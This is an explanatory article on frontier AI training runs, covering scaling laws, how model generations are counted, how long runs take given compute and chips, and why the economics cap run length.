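# How long frontier AI training runs take, how many model generations there have been, and when diminishing returns can be judged

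## What is a training generation, and what would diminishing returns mean?

A large language model is a program that reads and writes text. Developers train one by using software to adjust billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until the model predicts text well. Frontier models are those that, at the time of their release, are the most capable or took the most computing to train. Each takes months to make, so there are only a handful from which to judge whether AI is still improving as fast as it was. Developers can rarely repeat a training run to check the result. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) noted in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that it is typically feasible to train a model of the largest size only once.

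When a new model disappoints, it is hard to tell whether it is a one-off or part of a stall, meaning a lasting fall in the rate of improvement to well below the earlier trend. This is partly because data are scarce and partly because people use "generation" and "diminishing returns" in several senses, so a claim that is true in one sense can be false in another.

### How developers make and measure a model

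Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist at OpenAI, described the process in November 2026 as building a large computer, using it to pretrain a model on a very large and unsorted body of data, and then applying further techniques to draw out what the model can do. Pretraining is the first and usually the longest stage, and it produces the base model. During pretraining, the model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a stretch of text, and the software adjusts the parameters so that the model gives the correct token a higher probability.

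Post-training is everything after pretraining. It includes fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model tries tasks and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 was pretrained on public and licensed data, then trained using RL with human feedback. A developer can release several models built on the same pretrained base.

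Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that training takes. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates it at roughly six operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to calculate how to adjust the parameters. Hoffmann's team trained the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens, which by that estimate took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP.

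Loss is the average error of a model's next-token predictions on text it has not seen, so lower is better. It is calculated as the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and is also called log-perplexity. With natural logarithms, a loss of 1 corresponds to a typical probability of 37% for the right token, and a loss of 0.8 to 45%. Pachocki acknowledges a major limitation of loss, which is that it does not fall when a model learns to reason in writing before it answers, even though the model's abilities rise drastically.

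Two other measures track ability more directly. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines a model's scores on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number on a scale with no maximum. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time.

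### What counts as a generation

The simplest way to count model generations is by version number, so that GPT-5 is the generation after GPT-4. But developers choose these numbers, which need not correspond to any quantity, such as training compute. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI concentrated on scaling up post-training of a smaller model.

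One can instead count generations by fixed multiples of training compute. A speaker in an OpenAI discussion of GPT-4.5, quoted on the web page *GPT 4.5*, recalled the convention that each major GPT number stood for a hundredfold increment. This rule fits the mathematics of scaling best because it makes the steps equal in size, but it also makes them rare.

A third rule counts new base models, so all releases that share a base count as one generation. Counting this way shows how unevenly pretraining has progressed. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reviewed the losses that OpenAI published in November 2026 and found little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, even though the version numbers changed a lot in the almost three years between them. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens during that time, which may distort the comparison.

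A generation can also mean a new training method. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* placed GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 in one paradigm, unsupervised learning, and o1 and o3-mini in another, reasoning. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *How Does Claude 4 Think?*, Sholto Douglas, who works on RL at Anthropic, said the biggest change of the past year was that RL in language models "has finally worked", though he thought the proof was conclusive only for competitive programming and mathematics. By this definition, there are very few generations, and each differs in kind from the one before, so it is not obvious that they form a trend.

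The rule used to count generations affects which improvements are visible. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, took thousands of post-trained models and estimated, for each level of pretraining compute, the benchmark score that only the top 2% exceed. They fitted this boundary on one period's models and checked it against the next period's. The boundary barely moved on four of six benchmarks, but in mathematics it kept rising, so later models did better than earlier ones at the same pretraining compute. Counting generations by compute would miss that improvement, because it happened without an increase in compute. The main test covers models that anyone can download, up to early 2025, and most of those are well short of the frontier. It is therefore better evidence that models can improve without more pretraining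 compute than of how much frontier models have done so.

### Diminishing returns to what?

People often use "diminishing returns" to mean less gain per unit of compute. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue that these returns shrink so much that even a company that scales its models exponentially faster than its rivals will eventually have little advantage over them. *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that, at the high end, each tenfold increase in compute raises scores on the benchmark MMLU-Pro by only one or two percentage points.

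That number is weaker evidence than it looks, because a percentage score has a ceiling. A model at 90% can gain at most ten points, however much it improves. ECI is designed partly to avoid this problem. Its method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which treats each score as an S-shaped function of the gap between a model's capability and a benchmark's difficulty. When a test becomes too easy to separate two models, the comparison relies on harder tests. The method assumes that a single number can represent capability, which Ho and colleagues concede is false but adopt for simplicity.

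Diminishing returns can also mean that each generation brings a smaller gain than the last. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* describes a late 2024 report by the news site The Information that an OpenAI model called Orion beat earlier models, but by far less than GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3. The rate of progress also depends on how often new generations arrive, so if each one brings half the gain but they arrive twice as often, the rate stays the same.

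Returns per dollar can move differently again. The same article by Understanding AI lists Anthropic's prices at the time: $75 per million output tokens for Claude 3 Opus and $15 for the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which by Anthropic's account outperformed Opus on a number of benchmarks. A customer's money was buying much more than before, in the very months when reporters were describing disappointing training runs. (What a developer gets for a dollar spent on training is a separate matter.)

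The last measure is gain per year. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* uses it, comparing the growth of the best ECI score over one two-year span with its growth over the span before. Only a lasting fall in this rate is a stall. The other three measures can all fall without a stall, as long as developers keep multiplying their compute, find methods that do more with it (algorithmic progress), or release models more often.

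Conversely, improvement per year can stop while returns per unit of compute are still on trend, if developers stop scaling. Narayanan and Kapoor, in AI Snake Oil in 2024, gave the example of processor clock speeds in the 2000s. Manufacturers stopped competing on speed because they decided that raising it further cost too much and achieved too little, and nothing in the earlier trendline indicated that this would happen.

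### What the scaling law predicts

To say that a gain is too small, one needs to know how big it should have been. For loss, researchers have a formula. Kaplan and colleagues trained models across a wide range of sizes and found that loss falls smoothly as a power of training compute. With a floor added, the scaling law reads:

L = E + A·C^(−α)

L is the loss and C is the training compute. E is the irreducible loss, which remains however much compute is used, because even a perfect model could not fully predict text. The rest, A·C^(−α), is the reducible loss. A is its value when C = 1, and the exponent α determines how quickly it shrinks as compute grows.

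In a hypothetical case where α = 0.05, a hundredfold increase in compute would lower the reducible loss from 1 unit to 100^(−0.05), or about 0.79 units.

| Compute, relative to the start | Reducible loss | Drop from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | – |
| 100 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| 10,000 | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.50 | 0.13 |

The trend in this table holds throughout. Each step removes the same 21% of what is left, so each drop is smaller than the last. The decline per unit of compute is far steeper. After one hundredfold rise, an extra unit brings about 1/126 of the improvement it brought at the start. *Scaling Down the Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that power-law improvement inherently has diminishing returns. These diminishing returns were present from the first small models onwards.

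Measured exponents depend on the form of the law. Kaplan and colleagues measured about 0.050, but their formula has no floor, so the exponent applies to the whole loss. Hoffmann and colleagues included a floor and split the reducible loss into one part for having too few parameters and another for having too little data. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, gives their fitted values as a floor of 1.69 and exponents of 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data. If a developer divides extra compute between parameters and data in the best proportion, those values imply an exponent of about 0.155 for compute, so a hundredfold rise multiplies the reducible loss by 0.49. This fit predicts a total loss of about 1.92 for Chinchilla, including the floor, so a model trained with a hundred times as much compute would be on trend if its total loss were about 1.80, only 6% lower.

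Gains should therefore be expected to shrink, and a smaller gain doesn't by itself show that anything has changed. The new model's result should be compared with the curve's prediction for the compute used to train it. Comparing its gain with the previous one is misleading, especially when the steps in compute are unequal. Suppose a developer in the invented case has reached the second row of the table and then raises compute tenfold instead of a hundredfold. The reducible loss falls from 0.79 to 0.71. That drop of 0.09 is less than half the previous drop of 0.21, even though the law holds perfectly.

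The curve is an imperfect yardstick. When *Chinchilla Scaling* refitted the law to 240 data points, the data exponent was 0.37 instead of 0.28, which changes the predicted effect of a hundredfold rise in compute from 0.49 to about 0.44. Nobody knows where the floor is, either, and Pachocki says this of OpenAI's own evaluation data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls a power law "a local empirical model", meaning that it describes the range where researchers have measured it and may fail further out. If it did fail, several models in a row would have a higher loss than predicted.

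Researchers also disagree about how loss relates to ability. Pachocki expects visible gains to slow as loss nears its floor, but each small gain to mean a larger leap in intelligence. If he is right, models' abilities could improve at a steady or faster rate even as the loss curve flattens. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that scaling laws quantify only the improvement in next-word prediction, and that new abilities do not appear with comparable regularity. The two positions overlap somewhat, since Pachocki also says it was not clear in advance which capabilities would appear at which loss.

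GPT-4 is a good example of how to make this comparison. Shortly after training began, OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor to smaller models trained with up to 10,000 times less compute, and used it to predict GPT-4's final loss with high accuracy. OpenAI also predicted the share of Python programming problems GPT-4 would solve in a benchmark called HumanEval. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions held up well except for the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted. OpenAI published both curves with compute rescaled so that GPT-4 equals 1, and did not disclose the actual amount. Outsiders could therefore see how close GPT-4 came to the predictions, but could not calculate how well the next model should perform.

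## How long does a frontier training run take?

The few available figures put the length of a frontier training run at roughly two to four months. Most are leaks or estimates, because the leading developers no longer publish the details. Outsiders can still work out which lengths are plausible, since the length depends on how much computation the training requires and how fast the developer's chips can do it.

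### Calculating the length of a run

The formula is:

duration = training compute ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × utilisation)

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Peak speed is the most FLOP per second that one chip can perform. Utilisation is the fraction of that peak that goes into useful training arithmetic. Chips lose the rest while waiting for data, for other chips or for a fault to be fixed.

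A small run makes a good test of the formula because its developers published every number. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens using 160 Nvidia GH200 chips. At six operations per parameter per token, the run required 9 × 10²¹ FLOP. Each chip sustained about 4.15 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, or roughly 42% of its peak. The formula gives just under 38 hours, and the run took about 40.

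GPT-4 is harder, because OpenAI did not disclose the inputs. The usual numbers go back to a leak that Patel and Wong (2023), in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, wrote up for subscribers of the research firm SemiAnalysis. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, the leaked data suggest that OpenAI used around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An anonymous repost, Metaverse Imagen's *GPT-4 Tokens*, adds training compute of about 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP and utilisation of 32% to 36%. An A100's peak speed is 3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. With compute rounded to 2.1 × 10²⁵ and utilisation set at 35%, the formula gives:

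2.1 × 10²⁵ ÷ (25,000 × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ × 0.35) ≈ 7.7 million seconds ≈ 89 days

That is within a day of the reported range, but the match proves little. Putting the leak's own compute and utilisation into the formula gives 89 to 100 days, which is almost exactly the leak's range for the duration. Whoever compiled the numbers may have calculated one from the others, so they could agree with each other and still all be wrong. With 10,000 chips instead of 25,000, the same run would have taken more than seven months.

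On newer hardware, a bigger model can take less time. Suppose a developer wants 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than twice GPT-4's compute, and has 100,000 chips that each peak at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, about the speed of Nvidia's H100. At 40% utilisation:

5 × 10²⁵ ÷ (100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40) ≈ 1.25 million seconds ≈ 14 days

The length of a run is a poor guide to the size of the model. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimated that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site could already complete 23 GPT-4-scale runs a month. If the whole site could work on one such run with no loss of efficiency, it would finish in about 31 hours.

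In practice, adding chips loses some efficiency because they have more data to exchange. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports that when the developers of Solar Open, a 102-billion-parameter model, went from 16 servers to 60, throughput (evidently per chip) fell from 5,500 to 4,267 tokens per second. Until they retuned the software, 3.75 times the hardware did only about 2.9 times the work.

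The 40% in the example is therefore an assumption. It falls within the 39% to 42% range in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, but those runs used at most 160 chips. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumed 15% to 35% for pretraining at two Chinese developers, whose chips have slower memory and connections. At 20%, the two-week run would take four weeks.

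A developer must also decide how many of its chips to commit. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need at least 200,000 chips, and he estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 at the start of 2025. By the formula, the run would take 145 days on 200,000 chips as fast as the H100 at 40% utilisation. More chips would shorten the run, but OpenAI also needed chips to serve users and run experiments. He thought that committing about half of OpenAI's chips for three months "would be pretty irresponsible".

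### Which run lengths are on record

Developers of open models publish the most about their training runs. DeepSeek reported the total chip-hours for all of DeepSeek-V3's training, where a chip-hour is one chip working for one hour. Dividing that total by the number of chips gives about 57 days, without any guess about utilisation. If some chips stood idle between stages, the calendar time was longer.

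More recently, a team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence released six models with training logs that let anyone time each stage. *K2-Horizon* (2026) puts post-training for the largest at 13.3 days. That model has 375 billion parameters but uses only about 23.6 billion for each token. It was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens, which works out to about 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is a tenth of the leaked figure for GPT-4, and the best-documented runs tend to be well short of the frontier.

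| Model | Length | What it covers | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-billion-parameter model in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* | about 40 hours | Pretraining | Disclosed |
| K2-Horizon, largest model | 13.3 days | Post-training only | Disclosed |
| DeepSeek-V3 | about 57 days | All training | Calculated from disclosed chip-hours |
| GPT-4 | 90–100 days | Main training run | Leaked |
| GPT-6 Astra | 90–120 days | Unclear | Press estimate, no source given |

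The last row, for GPT-6 Astra, needs the most caution because its figure of 90 to 120 days comes from the news site Infobae, which does not attribute it to anyone. OpenAI released the model in September 2026 and said it came from the company's largest training run yet, on more than 100,000 chips in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* reported a similar count from Huang, Nvidia's chief executive.

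Infobae also estimates the cost at between $500 million and $1 billion, but this doesn't support the duration estimate, because the cost depends on the duration. At $2.50 per chip-hour, 100,000 chips cost $540 million over 90 days, and at $3.50 they cost about $1 billion over 120 days. After rounding, these figures match the two ends of Infobae's range.

Astra's chips each peak at about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 of them would perform about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days and 10²⁷ in 120. A run that large is possible, though You had not expected a pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP before 2027. The same machine could finish a run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in under six days. Without a figure for total compute, the chip count is consistent with a run of anywhere from a week to several months.

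It is also unclear which stage of training the chip count describes. OpenAI and Nvidia said that GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, was trained on a cluster of 100,000 chips. Kan, Nanos and Kruse (2026) wrote in *The Coding Assistant Breakdown* that only its RL, not its pretraining, reached that scale. They published no evidence for this, but if they are right, using 100,000 chips in the formula would make GPT-5.5's pretraining run seem much shorter than it was. The same mistake is possible with Astra.

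OpenAI could easily settle these questions but has chosen not to. When asked about Astra's size and design in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman said the company was not talking about internal details. European rules now require some disclosure about training data, but only in broad bands. In its *GPT-5.5 EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content*, OpenAI ticked the top box for text, "More than 10 trillion tokens". That gives a minimum for the amount of data, but calculating compute from it would also require the number of parameters.

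### Runs have been getting longer

Epoch AI estimates that training time for frontier models released since 2020 grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 1.5. At that rate, it doubles roughly every two years. The estimate comes from fitting a line to the logarithm of training time against publication date. It covers the 38 models that were among the five largest by training compute when they came out and for which Epoch AI had an estimate of training time.

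Runs got longer even as chips got faster because training compute grew faster than the speed of the clusters. According to a separate analysis by Epoch AI, developers used about 1.7 times as many chips each year, and each chip was about 1.4 times as fast, so the combined speed of a cluster grew roughly 2.4-fold a year. Training compute grew about 4.2-fold a year. Longer runs made up most of the difference and accounted for about a third of the total growth in compute. Utilisation also improved slightly.

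In this second analysis, which uses a different selection of models, training time grows by a factor of 1.53 a year instead of 1.4, with 80% of the resampled estimates between 1.37 and 1.71. The two estimates are compatible, and the gap between them roughly shows how much the result depends on which models are included. Over five years, growth of 1.4 times a year makes a run 5.4 times as long, while 1.53 makes it 8.4 times as long.

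The more serious problem is that both trends can include only models with a known or estimated training time. If the leading developers stop disclosing, the trends will depend on leaks and on companies that publish, many of which have far smaller clusters. The latest runs may also be off the trend, even if it has been steady until now. Epoch AI expected training times to reach an economic ceiling of roughly nine months in about May 2027. Following its line back to September 2026, Astra's date, gives about seven months for a frontier model. The press estimate for Astra is around half that. Either the estimate is wrong, or OpenAI used its larger cluster to finish sooner, or RL and pretraining happened separately and the figure covers only one of them. There isn't enough public information to tell which.

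### What the length of the run leaves out

The final run starts late in a model's development, after small trial runs that the developer uses to choose settings. The small models behind OpenAI's predictions for GPT-4 were trained in such runs. A run a thousandth the size of GPT-4's would last about two hours on the full 25,000 chips, or nine days on 250 chips. Each trial is short, but a developer needs many, and the results of one often determine what to try next. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic, quoted by Transformer, said developers want to be sure they have the right algorithm before they commit a large amount of compute to it.

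*K2-Horizon* did this for the learning rate, which controls how far each step adjusts the parameters, and for the batch size, which is how much text the model processes per step. The team had planned a batch of 67 million tokens for the largest model, following DeepSeek-V3, but halved it after tests on much smaller models. It also generated around 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text for pretraining. The published timeline covers only the time that training jobs spent running. The whole project took longer, because between stages the team was preparing data, running experiments or waiting for chips.

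Problems during a run can force a team to repeat part of the training. The K2-Horizon team saved a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, about every 250 steps. When the loss suddenly jumped, the team normally went back to the latest checkpoint. During the largest model's pretraining, which took 450,000 steps, it had to go back further 40 times, by as many as 4,217 steps. Near step 200,500, the software resumed from the same checkpoint more than forty times and kept running into trouble until engineers went back to step 200,000. In the first of the run's two phases, 184 of the 267 jumps in loss happened in stretches of training that the team later discarded.

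A compute figure based on the final model's parameters and tokens excludes discarded work. A run with many failures will therefore take longer than the formula predicts, unless the utilisation figure already allows for them. The figure in the GPT-4 leak seems to, since Metaverse Imagen attributes part of the low utilisation to "an absurd number of failures" that forced restarts from checkpoints. This is another reason not to combine a utilisation figure from one source with a chip count from another.

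Post-training the largest K2-Horizon model took 13.3 days, with 4.7 days of RL and 8.6 days of fine-tuning. The team shortened the RL by training separate versions of the model at the same time on different kinds of task, such as search and scientific reasoning. It then merged them, which took a few minutes. The 4.7 days cover only the longest sequence of steps in this work, so they understate how much computing it took.

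At the frontier, post-training may take a much larger share. By late 2025, its cost was becoming comparable to that of pretraining, according to Transformer. RL also uses chips less efficiently, because the model has to generate its attempts before the software can update it. A stage that requires only a modest amount of computation can therefore take a long time.

Testing can also delay a model's release without lengthening its training run. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that before releasing Astra, the company had its own staff and outside experts test the model's hacking ability with its production safeguards switched off. OpenAI then gave access to a limited set of organisations before opening the model to everyone else.

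Some published compute totals leave out part of the work of developing a model. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists the chip-hours for each stage of a model's training, which add up to about 53,000, with about a third spent on fine-tuning. The list covers only the work that led directly to the released model, and excludes tests, discarded runs, retries and experimental branches. Converting even the listed chip-hours into a duration requires knowing how many chips were running.

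### How much research compute goes into final runs

Spending gives some idea of how much work happens outside the final training run. Denain and Wu, writing for Epoch AI, compared what three developers spent on computing for research and development with the estimated cost of the final training runs for their released models, including post-training. The OpenAI numbers are estimates. The spending totals for the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax come from documents the companies published before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

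| Developer | Period | Research compute spending | Share in final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

Denain and Wu estimated the cost of a run by dividing its training compute by a chip's peak speed and utilisation to get chip-hours, then multiplying by a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. The formula is similar to the one for duration, but it doesn't include the number of chips. A thousand chips for a hundred hours cost the same as a hundred chips for a thousand hours, so the length of a run cannot be calculated from what the developer spent on it.

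Followers might need fewer experiments than leaders, because they can copy what has worked, and so put more of their compute into final runs. MiniMax fits this pattern, but Z.ai does not. MiniMax's share is the least certain of the three, because about 40% of its estimated training cost comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Leaving the Hailuo models out of the final runs lowers the share to 12.2% (90% interval 6.4% to 23.5%), which is probably too low because the total still includes research spending on Hailuo. The differences between the companies mean little, because there are only three of them and the margins are so wide.

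The claim that final runs account for a minority of spending is much better supported, because it holds for companies of very different sizes in two countries. Final runs probably account for a larger share of computation than of spending, since experiments tend to leave chips idle more often. The spending shares also don't directly measure how long each stage takes, because experiments for the next model can continue while the current one is training. But if OpenAI had used more chips to cut its final runs in 2024 from three months to two weeks, it would still have had to do about nine-tenths of its research computing.

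## Why do developers not train for longer?

Most frontier training runs on record last only two to four months, partly because the gain from training longer is modest. Training for twice as long on the same chips doubles the compute, but according to Hoffmann and colleagues' fit, this removes only about 10% of the reducible loss. A longer run also ties up chips, delays the release and commits the developer to methods that may soon be out of date.

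Meta stopped training the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 in 2024 while the model was still learning, because the company also wanted its chips for testing ideas for Llama 4. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Mark Zuckerberg*, Meta's chief executive said the company had trained the model on around 15 trillion tokens and had expected its improvement to level off more than it did.

Zuckerberg described a judgement call, but researchers at Epoch AI have tried to calculate the longest run that could make economic sense. They focused on one drawback, which is that a developer that starts training today misses out on next year's chips and methods.

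### When to start a run that has a deadline

In 1999, Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues asked in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* when a researcher should buy a computer for a long calculation if computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months. They found that starting at once is fastest if the job would take less than 26 months on a current machine, but that waiting to buy a faster one is better for longer jobs. For example, a job that would take 41.2 months today finishes about three months sooner if the researcher waits a year to buy the computer. The 26-month threshold is the time computing power per dollar takes to grow by a factor of e, or about 2.72.

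Gottbrath and colleagues held the amount of work constant and looked for the earliest finish. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, held the finish constant and looked for the most work. In their calculation, a developer needs a model by a deadline T and chooses a start date S. The amount of computation per year that a dollar of hardware provides grows exponentially:

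H(t) = H₀·e^(gt)

H₀ is the amount at the outset and g is the growth rate. The developer buys its chips at S and runs them until T, so the total compute per dollar is:

F(S) = H(S)·(T − S)

Starting later means better hardware but less time to use it. To find the best start date, differentiate with respect to S:

dF/dS = H(S)·[g·(T − S) − 1]

This is zero when T − S = 1/g, which is the best length for the run. This length depends only on the growth rate, not on the deadline or the size of the budget. Each day of delay improves the hardware by the same small percentage, but it removes a larger percentage of a short run than of a long one. Waiting helps until the two percentages are equal.

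Sevilla and colleagues used an earlier estimate that hardware price-performance doubles every 2.46 years, which makes g about 0.281 and the best length about 3.6 years. Suppose a developer has a deadline six years away:

| Start, years from now | Length of run, years | Hardware per dollar, relative to now | Total compute per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 1.00 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 1.32 | 6.6 |
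| 2.4 | 3.6 | 1.96 | 7.1 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 3.08 | 6.2 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 4.08 | 4.1 |

A developer that starts immediately ends up with less compute than a rival that waits 2.4 years and spends the same amount. The calculation gives an upper limit on run length because a later run on better hardware would overtake one that lasted much longer than 3.6 years.

The result assumes that the developer has a fixed deadline and a budget that does not grow, and that it buys its chips instead of renting them and keeps the same ones throughout the run. It also assumes that hardware improves smoothly and predictably, while training methods do not improve. Several of these assumptions are clearly unrealistic for AI, and Sevilla and colleagues went on to relax them.

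### How better methods and bigger budgets shorten the run

If training methods improve, a run that starts later gets more out of each unit of compute. Sevilla and colleagues used a measurement from image recognition, where the compute needed for a given result had fallen 44-fold over seven years, a growth rate of 0.541 a year. Adding this to the hardware rate gives 1/(0.281 + 0.541), or about 1.2 years.

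Growing budgets are another reason to wait. Spending on large training runs was growing about 2.8-fold a year (a rate of about 1.03), much faster than hardware was improving. With hardware, methods and budgets all included, the total growth rate is 1.85 and the best length for a training run is only 6.5 months.

| What improves while the developer waits | Chips added during the run? | Best length |
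|---|---|---|
| Hardware | No | 3.6 years |
| Hardware and methods | No | 1.2 years |
| Hardware and budget | No | 9.1 months |
| Hardware, methods and budget | No | 6.5 months |
| Hardware and budget | Yes | 3.6 years |
| Hardware, methods and budget | Yes | 10.2 months |

The last two rows cover a developer that can save a partly trained model and continue training it on more chips. This developer can spend new money as it comes in, so it does not have to delay the start to benefit from a growing budget. If methods are not improving, the best training length goes back to 3.6 years.

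In May 2026, Epoch AI added the case in the last row, where the developer can add chips during the run but the training method is more or less fixed from the start. A developer that starts early therefore uses an older method on all its compute, including the compute from the newest chips. The best length is 10.2 months, shorter than the 1.2 years for a developer whose budget never grows. When the budget is growing, much of the compute arrives late in the run, so a developer that starts later loses little compute and can use a better method on the rest.

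Sevilla and colleagues discussed the other three assumptions without calculating their effect. They expected uncertainty to make runs shorter, because a developer that cannot predict the next few years should avoid committing its money for long. They defended the fixed deadline by imagining many laboratories that start runs at different times. In any quarter, the laboratory that releases the most compute-intensive model will be the one whose run was closest to the best length, even if nobody planned it.

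This reasoning is harder to apply to rented chips. A developer that can rent as many chips as it likes should wait until just before the deadline and train very briefly on a huge number of them. Sevilla and colleagues mostly didn't explore this case because they were interested in the largest models, and some companies that train them, such as Google and Meta, own their hardware.

### Newer growth rates and the limit they imply

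In July 2025, Epoch AI redid the calculation for improving hardware and methods. It estimated that algorithmic progress cut the compute needed for a given result threefold each year, and that hardware price-performance improved 1.35-fold. Growth rates in the formula are natural logarithms of these multiples, so the best length is:

1 ÷ (ln 3 + ln 1.35) = 1 ÷ (1.10 + 0.30) ≈ 0.72 years ≈ 8.6 months

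The uncertainty in the two rates gives an interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months for the limit. Observed run lengths were growing about 1.4-fold a year. At that rate, they would reach the limit around May 2027, with a range of August 2025 to September 2029. After that, developers would have to add chips faster to keep training compute growing at the same pace.

Epoch AI left growing budgets out of this estimate because it thought developers could add newly bought chips during a run. But the case it added in 2026 shows that budgets still matter when methods are improving. If budgets grow as fast as in the 2022 calculation, the 2026 formula with the newer hardware and algorithm rates gives about 6.6 months instead of 8.6.

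The rate of algorithmic progress matters even more. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues put it at about sixfold a year. Neither they nor Epoch AI published a run length based on that rate, but it is easy to put it into the same formula:

1 ÷ (ln 6 + ln 1.35) = 1 ÷ (1.79 + 0.30) ≈ 0.48 years ≈ 5.7 months

At the same rate of growth in run length, training runs would have reached this lower limit in early 2026, more than a year sooner than Epoch AI's central estimate.

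But the sixfold figure is very uncertain. To separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute, Ho and colleagues looked at three families of Meta's Llama models. Models within a family used the same training recipe but different amounts of compute, so comparing them shows how much compute alone improves capability. They attributed the rest of the improvement in frontier models to algorithmic progress. Using the original Llama family, they estimated about fivefold progress a year, compared with fourfold using Llama 2 and twentyfold using Llama 3.1. They were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it.

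The full range of estimates for how much methods improve each year runs from a factor of 1 to a factor of 50. A factor of 1 means methods are not improving at all, and the best length for a training run is then more than three years. At a factor of 50, it is less than three months. With a range this wide, the calculation can't be used to tell whether today's runs are too long or too short.

Other estimates do little to narrow this. Anson Ho, the Rosetta Stone paper's lead author, reviewed the evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). The published estimates, including their error bars, ranged from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. His best guess was about tenfold a year once post-training is included, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and 50-fold.

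Some lower estimates measure a different kind of efficiency. *The Price of Progress* (2025) measured the cost of running a model at a given level of benchmark performance. It used open models to control for competition, subtracted the fall in hardware prices, and found algorithmic progress of around threefold a year. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, combined a similar measure with three estimates from training and arrived at about 2.5-fold. Tadepalli was estimating how much work AI researchers could do with a given amount of computing, so the cost of running models was the right measure. A developer deciding when to start a training run needs to know how quickly training is getting cheaper, which may differ from how quickly running models is getting cheaper.

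### Does better training arrive steadily?

The formula assumes that methods improve a little every day, so even an accurate average rate of improvement would not settle how long to train. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that a few large changes account for most of the measured gains. At 2023 levels of compute, the move from LSTMs, an older design for language models, to the Transformer, which current models use, made up 72% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Most of the rest came from the better balance between model size and data that Hoffmann and colleagues found.

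These changes also help more at larger scales. In the paper's experiments, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Methods would therefore seem to improve from year to year as the best models used more compute, even if nobody had invented anything new. A developer who waits but uses the same amount of compute doesn't get that kind of gain. If much of the measured progress is of this kind, the formula overstates the benefit of waiting, and the best run is longer than the formula implies.

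According to Epoch AI, the paper's results imply about 2.2-fold progress a year at 10²³ FLOP. The experiments went no higher than 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the estimate extrapolates over five orders of magnitude. It also leaves out gains from better data and post-training.

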